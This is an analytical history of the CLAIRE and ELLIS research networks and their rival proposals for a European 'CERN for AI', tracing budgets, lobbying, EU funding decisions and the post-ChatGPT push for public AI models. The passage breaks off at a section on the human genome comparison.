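# CLAIRE, ELLIS and the proposals for a European "CERN for AI" since 2018

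## 2017–2018: two proposals for a European AI laboratory

CLAIRE and ELLIS are networks of academic researchers that, since 2018, have asked European governments to fund artificial intelligence research on a scale that no single European country has attempted. CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, launched in June 2018 and later changed its name to CAIRNE. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, began as an open letter in April 2018 and became a society that December. Both groups worried that American and Chinese money was drawing the best people out of European universities and that Europe would end up importing a decisive technology, but they designed quite different laboratories in response.

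Only CLAIRE asks for a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The founders of ELLIS modelled it on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL). Newspapers blurred the difference from the start. The Guardian's *Scientists plan huge European AI hub to compete with US* (2018), published a day before the official date of the ELLIS letter, reported that the new institute would exist for much the same reasons as CERN.

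### CERN and EMBL

Twelve European nations established CERN by treaty in 1954, as Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* recounts, and its member states pay for it. According to the online magazine How We Get To Next, the purpose was to catch up with American and Soviet physics after the Second World War, and a joint laboratory let the countries split the cost of the equipment. CERN now employs about 2,500 people, but much of its science happens elsewhere. Physicists at laboratories all over Europe agree on a question, design the experiment together, use the shared machines near Geneva and publish jointly.

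Like CERN, EMBL is an intergovernmental body, but it has no single large machine at its centre and works from six sites, as Science Business reported in 2018. The two models are more alike than the later dispute suggests. *We Need a CERN for AI* (Rüland 2025), a history of the campaign based mainly on interviews, notes that EMBL's early advocates borrowed the physicists' prestige and spoke of a "Conseil Européen de la Recherche Biologique". In both models, governments make a long-term commitment and share the funding. They differ in how much is concentrated in one place.

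### Where the phrase came from

In June 2017 Gary Marcus, then a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, gave a keynote at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. According to Rüland, Marcus said that small academic laboratories might not be enough, and that CERN's approach, in which thousands of scientists work on a common task, could suit AI, particularly in areas that companies neglect.

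Marcus followed with a *New York Times* article that July, which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat also carried. The argument rested on one example, a machine that can really read. Such a machine has to parse sentences, connect their content with other knowledge and draw inferences, and Marcus argued that each of these is a lifetime of work for a university laboratory. Companies have the money, in this account, but because they have to report quarterly results, they tend to spend it on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. Marcus thought CERN avoided both problems because its physicists pursue large, tightly defined projects and share the results with the world. Marcus wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, with the result as a public good. The article contains neither a plan for Europe in particular nor the phrase "CERN for AI".

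Marcus's argument about companies has not held up well. He cited OpenAI, which then had about 50 staff, to show how tiny even the largest open efforts were. Five years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and companies turned out to be willing to pay for machine reading after all. The European campaigners kept his argument about who should own the results.

Philipp Slusallek arrived at the same idea and told Rüland that he had not heard of Marcus's proposal when he did. Slusallek, who trained as a physicist, is a professor of computer graphics at Saarland University and a scientific director at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). He learned about CERN's methods through FuturICT, a bid for one of the EU's "Flagships", which are ten-year research programmes worth about €1 billion each. FuturICT's managers had asked CERN for advice on running something so large. Slusallek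 drew a mostly political lesson, that physicists got their money because they had agreed on a few common objectives. He first called for a CERN for AI at an OECD conference in October 2017. He then wrote an essay for the OECD's forum, dated 8 January 2018 in *CERN for AI*, CLAIRE's reading list on the phrase. In the essay he complained that AI groups worked in isolation, each with its own methods, infrastructure and datasets.

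Slusallek's slides *Artificial Intelligence & Digital Reality*, which share the essay's title, illustrate the complaint with self-driving cars. A car has to cope with a child stepping into the road, but this happens so rarely that recordings of real traffic will never contain enough examples to learn from. Engineers therefore have to generate them in simulation. A convincing simulation needs separate models of geometry, materials, motion and human behaviour, and someone then has to check the synthetic data against real data. Researchers had many promising partial results, Slusallek wrote, "but largely islands". As with Marcus's reading machines, the work has too many components for any one laboratory.

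In his slides, Slusallek equated the "CERN for AI" with a Flagship bid called "Humane AI", priced at €100 million a year for ten years. At this stage he meant a research programme, and the slides show no central site. Others used the phrase differently, so supporting a CERN for AI in early 2018 did not commit anyone to a very specific plan. Officials reporting on a European Commission seminar in late 2017 mentioned "a type of CERN for AI" as a place for experts to discuss the fundamentals of the technology (Rüland infers that Slusallek had raised the idea there). Hill (2018), in *Why we need a CERN for AI*, credited the idea to Marcus and described a worldwide consortium for pure AI science.

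### The ELLIS letter

Almost 200 researchers signed the ELLIS open letter of 24 April 2018, which ELLIS (2018) keeps online with later additions. They wrote that the line between university and company research was vanishing, that American or Chinese owners controlled most of the leading companies, and that American recruiters were pursuing virtually everyone at the top of Europe's few strong groups. AI had plenty of research funding, they argued, and the bottleneck was a lack of European posts that could keep people who were able to work anywhere. They could name only a few types of such posts, such as directorships at Germany's Max Planck institutes and full professorships at ETH Zurich.

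ELLIS would be an intergovernmental organisation modelled on EMBL, with laboratories at the best academic sites in the partner countries. In an earlier version of the text, ELLIS's *Initiative to establish a European Lab for Learning & Intelligent Systems*, the signatories suggested France and Germany as the first partners and hoped that the Netherlands, Switzerland, Britain and Israel would join. They later widened the invitation but kept academic excellence as the only criterion for choosing sites.

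The posts would be permanent. A researcher could join straight after a doctorate and would get a decision on tenure within four years, while senior recruits would normally have tenure from the first day. Part-time fellows, with their main job in a university or company anywhere in Europe, would normally spend at least a month a year at an ELLIS institute, and doctoral students would spend at least a year at a second site. Under the letter's recruiting rule, researchers from other countries would choose the fellows in each country, so that nobody could get in through lobbying by colleagues at home.

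The proposal covered only machine learning, meaning systems that learn from data. The signatories defined the field broadly, including much of computer vision and language processing and parts of robotics.

They suggested that each laboratory could aim for the scale of a major Max Planck institute, with around €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget that would rise to €30 million during the first ten years. They did not fix the number of laboratories, so any total is an illustration. Five would need €500 million for infrastructure and, at full size, up to €150 million a year. If their budgets rose evenly from zero over the decade, running costs would average €75 million a year, and the ten-year total, including infrastructure, would be about €1.25 billion.

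Most of that sum would not have to come from a common fund. Host countries would pay for their own laboratory's infrastructure and running costs, and would provide free housing and childcare for visitors. The EU, host countries, foundations and company donations would fund fellowships and studentships. A finance minister could therefore approve about €100 million in spending at home without waiting for four colleagues, which is a much easier request than a share in a building in another country.

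The signatories wanted basic research "independent of industry interests", but they also wanted companies nearby. ELLIS researchers could spend part of their week at a company laboratory, provided that joint work involving public money remained publishable. They could also found start-ups based on their own inventions, with leave of absence and temporary use of ELLIS's infrastructure. ELLIS would take a modest share and claim nothing more as long as the company was formed in a partner country.

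Bernhard Schölkopf, a Max Planck director in Tübingen and one of the scientists behind the plan, defended this to Science Business by arguing that companies would headhunt students anyway, so it was better that they did it from offices in Europe. When the founders set up the ELLIS society in Montreal on 6 December 2018, ELLIS (2018) listed Amazon, Facebook and Google as supporters, along with Bosch and Siemens. The letter had used American technology companies as its main example of who was taking Europe's researchers. The society had announced no funding at that point and planned to start small, with a few doctoral posts and fellowships that companies would sponsor. The intergovernmental organisation remained an eventual aim.

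### CLAIRE's network and hub

In 2017 Slusallek had mentioned his idea to Holger Hoos, a professor of machine learning at Leiden University. He, Hoos and Morten Irgens, a vice rector at Oslo Metropolitan University, wrote a vision document and launched CLAIRE on 18 June 2018 with 600 signatories. They were partly responding to the ELLIS letter. CLAIRE's *About* lists the letter as an inspiration, along with a declaration that April in which 25 European countries said they would do more on AI.

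In *A European Vision for AI*, Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek wanted the effort to cover "all of AI" and "all of Europe", and both aims differed from those of ELLIS. "All of AI" meant machine learning plus the older branches of the field, such as logical reasoning, planning, search and systems of interacting agents. They expected future applications to combine these methods. CLAIRE's *FAQ* gives automated reasoning as an example of why the older branches still mattered. Automated reasoning software works through chains of logic and helps engineers build reliable, bug-free chips, including those that run machine learning.

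For CLAIRE, "all of Europe" meant that a country did not already have to be strong in AI to take part. Its *Memo on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Europe*, a response to two articles in *The Economist* that September, conceded that a small group of committed nations would find it easier to agree, but argued that Europe needed the other countries' talent too. ELLIS, by contrast, proposed to put its laboratories where the best research groups already were.

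CLAIRE would be built on a broad network of laboratories, some of which would become "Centres of Excellence" serving their regions. Unlike ELLIS, it would also have a new central facility, the CLAIRE Hub, with a large data and computer centre, robotics laboratories, and test sites for areas such as autonomous transport, advanced agriculture and automated scientific experiments. The Hub would also keep a collection of datasets open to researchers across Europe. Its staff would be programmers, interface specialists and hardware technicians, and scientists would only visit. Hoos and colleagues compared it to an extended version of Dagstuhl, a German centre where computer scientists gather for short research meetings.

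The founders proposed a laboratory with no researchers of its own. Hoos told Riksen in *Toward a vibrant and exciting AI scene* (2018) that an elite institute with permanent posts would strip European countries of their leading AI researchers. Visitors would instead come from the network, work together for a while and take what they had learned home. Hoos later told Times Higher Education that the hub might host up to 800 researchers (*Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’*, 2020). Leading scholars would receive sizeable grants in exchange for spending part of their time there.

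To counter the brain drain, ELLIS would compete with Google by offering researchers a career, while CLAIRE would offer them equipment and colleagues and leave careers to the universities, whose pay and posts the ELLIS signatories considered the problem. CLAIRE did want fellowships and generous grants based on a researcher's track record, which would have helped. But its vision document leaves open whether a stay at a well-equipped hub could keep someone from taking a job in California.

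The phrase "CERN for AI" appears only once in that document, near the end, where it refers to the whole of CLAIRE as "the distributed 'CERN for AI'". Slusallek told Rüland that not all three founders liked the label, mostly because people associate CERN with a different field and a different way of working. They admired CERN's combination of many laboratories with one shared facility, and its name. Work done at CERN gets attention because it comes from CERN, and they wanted a European AI "trademark" of the same kind.

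They said CLAIRE would differ from CERN by working much more closely with industry and by being more distributed, because AI has "less need for reliance on a single experimental facility". The second difference weakens the analogy considerably. Physicists go to Geneva because they need the collider there. The case for an AI hub had to rest on weaker reasons, such as the value of meeting in person or the waste of building the same thing several times. Frank van Harmelen of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, a supporter, told Riksen that researchers needed infrastructure "at Google scale", including data, and that it made no sense to replicate it country by country.

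The vision document has no budget, and Hoos and colleagues wrote that they were deliberately leaving organisation and financing for later. An undated CLAIRE summary suggests funding of about ten times an EU Flagship, "in the same ballpark as CERN", for at least ten years. With Flagships at about €1 billion each, that implies about €10 billion over a decade, ten times what Slusallek's slides had proposed and roughly eight times the cost of five ELLIS laboratories. The money would come from the EU, national governments and industry. Rüland describes CLAIRE as wanting public funding, ideally from the Commission, so either CLAIRE came to favour public funding more strongly over the years or it never meant the industry share to be large.

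### Human-centred AI

CLAIRE's third theme, after covering all of AI and all of Europe, was "human-centred AI". Hoos and colleagues defined it as research that aims to augment human abilities rather than replace them, compensate for human bias and limitations, and protect the values that matter most to European societies. In its FAQ, the network added that systems should be, among other things, transparent, explainable and free of hidden discrimination. Van Harmelen preferred the term "hybrid intelligence", because "artificial intelligence" suggested to people that a computer would replace the radiologist.

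On its own, this is loose enough that most companies would sign up to every item, and a tool that augments one radiologist may well replace another. The founders seem to have seen the need for something firmer, because they also called for an "AI manifesto" modelled on the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955, in which leading scientists warned of the danger of nuclear weapons. The new manifesto would set limits on the responsible use of AI and define how to assess, with numbers where possible, whether a system stayed within them. It would also anticipate the consequences of deploying specialised systems and of creating "general, human-level AI". This was unusual for a funding appeal from the summer of 2018, because the founders were asking both for money to speed up a technology and for agreed, testable limits on it.

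In the memo on *The Economist*'s articles, CLAIRE also presented human-centred AI as a commercial opportunity for Europe and a middle way between the flawed American and Chinese extremes.

### The agreement of 2018

The two networks wanted to avoid a public fight. By October 2018 they had agreed to endorse each other's proposals as complementary and to coordinate their efforts, while each kept its own character. Hoos and colleagues had already said the ELLIS letter was well aligned with their vision. One person from ELLIS described the relationship to Rüland as a "friendly competition". Both networks made nearly the same case to politicians, that Europe was falling behind America and China.

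In the note added to the ELLIS letter to announce the agreement, the signatories qualified their endorsement. They said it was still important to keep the focus on learning-based methods, which they considered the engine of the current revolution and the best chance of approaching "human-level general intelligence". CLAIRE's founders wanted a manifesto to address the consequences of such intelligence. The ELLIS note describes the hub in one sentence, as a central facility without permanent scientific staff, and includes no opinion on whether Europe should build it.

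## 2019–2022: one centre or many, and the lobbying in Brussels

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed in 2018, was the first group in Brussels to debate the hub, and its members could not agree on it. According to CLAIRE's *Updates*, six CLAIRE supporters belonged to the group when it first met, and the number later rose to ten. Slusallek was one of them, and two people told Rüland that he brought up the CERN for AI several times. Some members answered that politicians would never settle on a site, and others saw no need for a central facility in a field like AI. The group left the idea out of all its reports, including its ethics guidelines of April 2019 and its recommendations on policy and investment that June. ELLIS's position paper called the group "biased towards classical rule-based AI", meaning the older branches of the field that CLAIRE wanted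 to keep.

CLAIRE did better with governments. Italy sent a letter of support in November 2018, and Belgium, Czechia, Slovakia, Luxembourg, Spain, Finland, Greece and the Netherlands followed during 2019. CLAIRE saw the letters as a step towards national funding. France and Germany are not on the list, and a facility on CERN's scale would be hard to fund without them. Hoos and Slusallek did present the plan to a joint committee of the two countries' parliaments in July 2019, and Hoos described it to President Macron at a working dinner that October.

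In November 2019 Hoos and Irgens briefed Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the Commission, at her request. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, visited CLAIRE's Brussels office on 18 February 2020.

### The White Paper's lighthouse

The next day the Commission published its White Paper on AI, a consultation document on regulation and investment. As Times Higher Education reported, the Commission warned that Europe could not continue with its fragmented research landscape, in which no centre was large enough to compete with the world's leading institutes. It proposed a single "lighthouse centre of research, innovation and expertise".

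CLAIRE took the White Paper's lighthouse centre to be the hub it had proposed. In the DFKI press release *CLAIRE welcomes new EU plan*, the network described the lighthouse as a European AI hub that would attract talent, and it later told members that the Commission had adopted all the key parts of its vision. That was a generous reading, because the Commission had not yet worked out the details and the same White Paper promised to support "excellence and testing centres", in the plural. Commission officials told Rüland that consultations before the White Paper had clearly shown that most of the AI community opposed a central hub, so it is unclear how a single lighthouse came to be included. Slusallek credited CLAIRE's lobbying. The timing of the meetings is consistent with that, but there is little other evidence.

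Opponents reacted within weeks. Amanda Crowfoot, secretary general of the European University Association, wrote that Europe's challenges "do not need a lighthouse", according to Research Professional News' *Bright ideas for a digital revolution ‘fall short’, European university leader says*. The same outlet had already reported that some AI specialists were opposed.

AIhub's *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020) lists the recommendations in CLAIRE's formal response of June 2020. Most concern wider policy, such as pairing regulation with swift investment in basic research, but the tenth is about the lighthouse. CLAIRE wanted it to have large-scale data and computing, and asked the Commission to choose the site by "politically neutral, externally validated criteria". It also asked that the centre not permanently draw talent away from the places that needed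 it most. In the full response, CLAIRE compared AI to the sequencing of the human genome in the 1990s, as something with consequences too large to leave to industry alone.

### Networks instead of a centre

The Commission had already allocated its first money, €50 million, in March 2020. It went to "networks of excellence", groupings of existing laboratories that would run for at least three years. The Commission selected five consortia. CLAIRE members coordinated four of them: TAILOR, Humane-AI-Net, AI4Media and VISION, which was set up to coordinate the others. ELLIS led the fifth, ELISE, with €12 million.

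CLAIRE called this a resounding success and described the money as preparation for much larger investments. Over three years, €50 million comes to less than €17 million a year. CLAIRE's member groups said they already spent more than €400 million a year on AI research and related work, so the funding for the new networks added about 4%, and some of it went to ELLIS.

The two networks, which had endorsed each other's plans in 2018, had tried to bid together, but by September 2019 they could not agree on who should run the three-year project. In CLAIRE's account, ELLIS proposed merging their bids on the foundations of AI with equal representation. CLAIRE had two conditions. The joint network had to keep a visible focus on human-centred, trustworthy AI, and CLAIRE's candidate, Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University, had to coordinate it unless the two sides could share the role. ELLIS refused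 and instead asked for full control of one part of CLAIRE's bid and its budget, an arrangement that both sides called a "room in your house". CLAIRE agreed on 14 September 2019. Five days later ELLIS withdrew the offer, explaining much later that it had needed the same arrangement in several bids and had not got it. This is only one side's version, written for members who wanted to know what had gone wrong.

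### From one lighthouse to several

At a hearing of the European Parliament's special committee on AI on 23 March 2021, Khalil Rouhana, deputy head of the Commission's digital department (DG CONNECT), announced "targeted investment into lighthouses of AI research", rather than the single lighthouse proposed earlier. Science Business' *Call for a ‘CERN for AI’ as Parliament hears warnings* (2021) reports that Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish centre-right member, objected. He wanted a CERN for AI in "the most competitive AI region of Europe" and argued that concentrated money would achieve more. Two of the experts agreed with him. Marina Geymonat, head of AI at Telecom Italia, wanted to put all the money into a single centre, and Volker Markl, a database researcher at TU Berlin, said that decentralised projects with many stakeholders never reached economies of scale.

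Rüland writes that several members of Parliament took up the proposal, and suggests that CLAIRE's lobbying helped, but the evidence is thin. CLAIRE started contacting members in December 2019, and an ELLIS interviewee critical of the hub told Rüland that Hoos had approached several of them. However, Science Business names only Warborn as a supporter. The committee's summary, the European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on ‘AI and Competitiveness’* (2021), has a passage close to Markl's argument, about an infrastructure with a single vision and fewer stakeholders, but does not mention a CERN for AI or a central laboratory. When Parliament as a whole later urged the Commission to move faster, it asked for lighthouses that would form networks of research organisations, according to Science Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence*.

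ELLIS was also lobbying, and by February 2022 it had presented its plan for a "multicentric" lighthouse to members of Parliament and asked for their support (ELLIS Alicante, 2022). One ELLIS member defended the term to Rüland by saying that lighthouses only guide ships to the harbour, while everything important happens in the city around it. A CLAIRE supporter, who could see the sense in a network or in one lighthouse, thought a distributed lighthouse was an oxymoron because "it is either or". Slusallek feared that several lighthouses would fragment the field further, and a consultant similarly said they would add a regional layer on top of the national programmes.

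In practice a lighthouse could be quite small. ELLIS Unit Freiburg's *ELIAS* describes the European Lighthouse of AI for Sustainability, which has 35 partners in 17 countries and about €11 million for four years, or some €79,000 per partner per year. This "virtual centre of excellence" needs no dedicated space and has little in common with the 2020 lighthouse centre, which was supposed to overcome fragmentation through scale.

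The Commission's largest offer to the two networks was a partnership with industry. In May 2021 CLAIRE, ELLIS and the European Association for Artificial Intelligence joined two industry-oriented associations, one for data and one for robotics, to found ADRA, the AI, Data and Robotics Association. A month later ADRA and the Commission agreed that the EU's research programme and private investors would each put €1.3 billion into the three fields by 2030. Irgens became a vice-president of ADRA.

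CLAIRE used ADRA to look for new supporters of the hub and found few. Rüland's interviewees said Commission officials there tended to ignore anything that was not already policy, and that the three fields were young and the people in them were busy with their own projects. Several prominent ELLIS members in ADRA also opposed the hub outright.

### The case for and against a hub

In *Ambitious multi-centric European AI lighthouse moving forward* (2022), ELLIS objected that particle physicists need access to expensive and unique machines, while AI researchers do not. CLAIRE's founders had partly conceded this in 2018. ELLIS did think that a lack of computing was holding back European groups, and in *Leading European AI scientists issue a call to action* (2019) it had asked for about €100 million across Europe that year. It wanted each country to buy its own computing, and suggested sharing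 it out according to publications at leading conferences. Markl's point about economies of scale is a fair reply to that, but it supports a large shared computer, which researchers can use remotely, and does not show that they need to work in the same building.

CLAIRE's argument for a central hub was "critical mass". Hoos told Times Higher Education that to compete with companies like Google, "sometimes you just have to get the right people together". Slusallek wanted the top researchers in one place so that they could agree on a few priorities, as physicists do. Daniela Diaconu, ELLIS's scientific coordinator, replied that people now put so many needs under the label of AI that no single organisation could meet them. The dispute over the hub suggests that Slusallek was right about the lack of agreement. But a shared building might not have fixed that, since the people involved had already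 met many times.

ELLIS also argued that a central body would isolate research from the industries, research communities and citizens it should serve. Because AI is useful almost everywhere, it said, researchers should be near the firms and public services that might adopt it. A spokesperson quoted in PR Newswire's *ELLIS is making progress with an ambitious multicentric approach to Artificial Intelligence* cited the United States and Canada as proof that having many centres works. CLAIRE could answer that its hub would supplement a network, and that researchers would visit in rotation and then return home. The isolation argument is much stronger against an institute with permanent researchers, which CLAIRE never proposed. Canada is also an awkward example for ELLIS, because its national strategy created three major institutes, in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton, which is closer to a few big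 centres than to a unit in every strong university town.

ELLIS claimed that a site in one country would absorb a large part of future EU funding "but not the talent", and that Europe's best researchers might then leave for America. It called this the most likely outcome and gave no evidence. Rotating researchers through the hub would address the concern about talent, since visitors would keep their jobs at home, but not the concern about money. ELLIS's sites would lose nothing if governments paid for the hub with new money, as CLAIRE wanted. But in September 2020 both networks had signed an open letter against cuts to the EU research budget, so ELLIS had good reason to expect total funding to be fixed.

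Choosing a site was also a problem. CLAIRE had anticipated this, and at a symposium in Rome in February 2019, with the Commission's encouragement, it started work on criteria and possible locations. Neutral criteria might have helped, but Warborn's criterion, the most competitive region, would have sent the hub to a country that was already strong, and the other countries would have had to vote for it. Someone from ADRA told Rüland that picking one country for a major facility "is always going to produce a problem for the Commission", because the Commission tries to level up the weaker states. Twelve governments managed to agree on a site for CERN, but the EU has 27 member states.

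Part of the dispute was about whether visitors to a shared centre produce better work than they would at home, and whether strong researchers follow the money. Someone could have studied existing visitor centres to find out. A Commission official told Rüland that CLAIRE's case was short of "evidence" and "facts", and ELLIS's prediction about talent had no better support. Better evidence about research would not have settled the arguments over the budget and the site, which were about who gets the money. A consultant told Rüland that ELLIS would "give themselves up" by backing a single CERN, since it already presented itself as a decentralised one. That explains why ELLIS fought the hub so hard, though its point about computing could still be correct.

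### What ELLIS built without a treaty

A laboratory like EMBL requires national commitments and a legal basis, so in April 2019 ELLIS proposed to start with smaller "units" at existing institutions, which it could set up without governments. The host of a unit invests at least €1.5 million a year for at least five years, including at least €300,000 a year for network activities such as exchange visits and workshops. By 2022 ELLIS had 34 units in 14 countries, which had committed more than €300 million of their own funds. Much of that probably paid for research that the hosts would have done anyway, so the minimum for network activities, €51 million over five years for 34 units, is a better measure of what ELLIS added.

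ELLIS modelled its fellow programmes on those of CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that gives each fellow C$30,000 a year to spend freely and brings the group together at two workshops. Each ELLIS programme covers one topic, from the theory of learning to health or climate. Fellows have more than ten years of research experience, while "scholars" are earlier in their careers. The doctoral programme pairs students with leading academic and industrial researchers. ELLIS designed it in 2019 for 200 students and wanted central funds to cover half the cost.

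The full-sized institutes proposed in the 2018 letter have taken longer to set up. Hans-Werner Hector, a private donor, paid for the first, in Tübingen, with support from the state of Baden-Württemberg and the Max Planck Society, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *Europe's first ELLIS Institute is launched in Tübingen*. A Finnish institute opened in November 2025 (ELLIS, 2025).

In late November 2026, ELLIS's *Strengthening Europe's Leadership in AI through Research Excellence* counted 52 sites (units and institutes combined) in 21 countries, 16 programmes, 701 fellows and scholars, and more than 400 doctoral students and postdocs. The newest sites include a unit in Ireland, which joined in October (Kitson, 2026, *Ireland joins European network of AI research labs*).

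The intergovernmental body does not exist, and ELLIS still says it aims to create a "multi-centric AI research laboratory". In 2025 ELLIS signed a memorandum of understanding with EMBL, the organisation it had set out to imitate. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, European countries agreed in December 2026 to set up a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Lab, but as a public-private venture.

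### Why the hub stalled

Rüland's 2025 study is the fullest account of the lobbying. She collected press articles and advocacy documents and held 19 formal interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, plus two informal ones. She used process tracing, which means reconstructing the chain of events behind a particular outcome, moving between evidence and theory until the explanation fits. The odd outcome she set out to explain was that the CERN for AI had reached the EU's informal agenda, the set of ideas that policymakers consider, but not its formal agenda, the set they intend to act on.

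Rüland found that CLAIRE lobbied officials directly, through consultations and the expert group, and reached members of Parliament through Hoos. It put more effort into indirect lobbying through newspaper interviews and opinion pieces, its own events, and forums such as ADRA. Political scientists often consider these weak tools in Brussels, because there is hardly a European public to appeal to. Rüland thinks they suited professors who had no time to be in Brussels regularly. CLAIRE used what she calls "big words" in all its lobbying, tying the hub to European values and, increasingly after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, to technological sovereignty.

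Her main explanation for the failure is that CLAIRE never won over its own field. Politicians took the split among researchers as a sign of uncertainty. Historians of CERN, by contrast, credit its founders with presenting themselves as united. CLAIRE's leaders were also inexperienced. Slusallek said he had trouble finding the right people in the Commission, and members disagreed about whether to court the press or officials. Officials wanted something like a cost-benefit analysis, which is hard for academics to produce in their spare time.

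The Commission was divided as well. Its research department favoured a publicly funded facility, while DG CONNECT wanted companies to pay a share. An official there complained that CLAIRE and ELLIS both expected the Commission to fund everything. A single large site also conflicted with the EU's habit of spreading research money over many small and medium-sized projects.

Rüland's last reason is the name. The CERN brand attracted attention, but critics found it misleading for a field without a collider. In a later summary, *How to lobby for large international science projects*, Rüland points out that EMBL's promoters had used the same comparison without harm, and suggests that they were better at presenting a central laboratory and a network as complementary. The name seems the weakest of the four reasons, because CLAIRE had offered a hub plus a network from the beginning, and ELLIS would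 have had the same financial motive to oppose it under any other name.

Rüland's interview sample leans towards CLAIRE. Supporters of the hub answered her requests more readily than opponents or policymakers did, so she asked interviewees to put her in touch with critics. Even so, seven of the 19 formal interviews were with people from CLAIRE, compared with three from ELLIS and two from Commission departments. Many interviewees were also recalling events from four or five years earlier, and ChatGPT had since changed how people saw the subject.

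One of Rüland's two affiliations was the Leiden Institute of Advanced Computer Science, where Hoos worked during CLAIRE's first years, according to Leiden University's *Major steps towards realising a bold vision for European Excellence in AI*. Her conclusions are hardly flattering to CLAIRE, so they show little sign of loyalty to it. The connection could still have made it easier for her to reach people on CLAIRE's side.

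## From 2022: the case for public AI models, and how open they would be

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and neither the two networks nor the Commission had expected it. A member of ADRA, the partnership with industry, told Rüland that the Commission was "a bit like a rabbit in the headlights". Another recalled researchers asking officials why the EU's research programme had not anticipated large language models, and the officials replying that it had been the researchers' job to tell them.

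ChatGPT also gave the hub a technical reason to put equipment in one place, which it had lacked since 2018. CLAIRE's founders had conceded that AI relied less than physics on a single facility, and ELLIS had based much of its opposition on that point. But training a large model takes thousands of processors that constantly exchange intermediate results, so even tiny delays between them slow the whole job. *Top researchers on the AI Act*, Hahn's 2023 article for the German technology site Heise, cites an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for several weeks on about 25,000 processors in one place, and that splitting the work among five sites would have taken at least ten times as long. Hahn's main source for this was Jenia Jitsev, scientific director of LAION, a German non-profit that builds open datasets and models. The estimated slowdown was too pessimistic for sites with very fast connections,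 since Google had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres by the end of 2023.

However, researchers do not have to move to use a big machine. *There is a Model for That* (Koth, 2025) describes how more than 1,000 people from over 70 countries built BLOOM, an open language model, with French public money. They trained it on a single supercomputer, Jean Zay, and divided the work among many groups. Bernhard Schölkopf, by then chair of ELLIS, told Hahn that any computing site needed "critical mass", the phrase CLAIRE had used about people. He still wanted several large clusters, because one project could block a single machine for months, and he doubted that EU countries would quickly agree on a site.

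### CLAIRE's statement of June 2023

Hoos and Irgens prepared CLAIRE's *AI made in Europe*, a statement of 26 June 2023, with contributions from Slusallek and others. In 2018 they had presented the hub largely as a place where researchers could work face to face. Now they asked for "publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure", together with research and "pre-competitive development", which stops short of a finished product. They argued that leadership in generative AI required more computing power than either the public or the private sector in Europe had. They also argued that a few foreign companies controlled the technology, mostly for short-term profit, and that Europe was becoming culturally as well as economically dependent, since AI systems carry their makers' values.

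In the 2023 statement, CLAIRE said that EU regulation was likely to succeed at least in part, but that EU investment had mostly failed because the Commission had spread its money over many modest projects and expected coordination to turn them into something large. In 2020 CLAIRE had called its share of the networks of excellence, which were also modest and distributed, a resounding success, and it now asked for those networks to continue on a larger scale and for longer. It also wanted immediate money for language processing and generative AI, grants for individual researchers, and someone at the top of the Commission to take charge of AI. The statement does not include a budget.

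### The moonshot and its €100 billion

CLAIRE and euRobotics published the budget on 7 November 2023 in *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). euRobotics is an association of about 250 robotics companies and research bodies, which helps to explain why the proposal also covers robots that interact safely with people and objects. The goal was to give Europeans "trustworthy European alternatives" to foreign companies' generative AI systems by the end of the decade. A CERN for AI would carry out the plan, with large-scale computing, test facilities and curated data. As in CLAIRE's earlier plans, researchers would come for a fixed time and then go home, but the centre would now also be expected to produce AI systems.

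"Trustworthy" referred to the EU's seven criteria: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. These came from the expert group that had failed to agree on the hub. CLAIRE and euRobotics wanted a goal that was "easily assessed as complete", like a moon landing, but they included no test for whether a system met the criteria. In 2018 CLAIRE's founders had asked for a manifesto with measurable limits on the use of AI, but neither of the 2023 texts mentions the manifesto.

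CLAIRE and euRobotics put the cost at roughly €100 billion of public money between 2024 and 2029, or €16.7 billion a year, which they put at 12 times CERN's budget. CLAIRE's earlier suggestion of ten Flagships over ten years had implied about €1 billion a year. EU members and associated countries, including Britain, would pay, and Canada, Japan and possibly the United States would be welcome to take part.

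The proposal does not divide the €100 billion into computers, staff and buildings, so the sum is hard to judge. LAION's co-founder Christoph Schuhmann told Hahn that a machine with 25,000 processors would cost around €2 billion. At that price, a machine with 100,000 processors would cost €8 billion, and buying three of them over six years would use about a quarter of the money. A competing design for a CERN for AI by a Brussels think tank, the Center for Future Generations (2024), has a budget of €35 billion over three years, which is about 70% of the moonshot's annual spending. The economist Wim Naudé called the €100 billion a "public subsidy lifeline" for a European industry that had been mediocre at best.

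CLAIRE and euRobotics promoted the plan in Brussels before the 2024 European elections, including at an April event for 100 invited guests, announced in CLAIRE's *Europe's Moonshot Ambitions for AI*. They used the CERN label less than before because, as one of Rüland's interviewees put it, the phrase "got tainted". By July several other associations also backed the moonshot, according to *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from CEPS, another Brussels think tank.

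That month von der Leyen proposed a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does, and a Euractiv headline described this as a "nod" to a €100 billion CERN for AI. The passage Rüland quotes from her proposal gives no amount. The figure was an estimate CLAIRE and euRobotics had made the previous November. MyPrivacy.blog's *Europe's €100 Billion CERN for AI Project*, which cites the Euractiv article, mistakenly attaches the sum to a distributed institute for AI in science, which the Commission's scientific advisers had proposed and CLAIRE opposed.

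### The genome and Celera

In its June 2023 statement, CLAIRE based its case for public ownership on a comparison with the human genome, one it had already made in 2020. According to the statement, one company, Celera Genomics, showed in the 1990s that it could sequence the genome and meant to profit from it. Governments, in this account, then launched a massive public effort under American leadership so that public researchers, and through them industry, would have the same knowledge.

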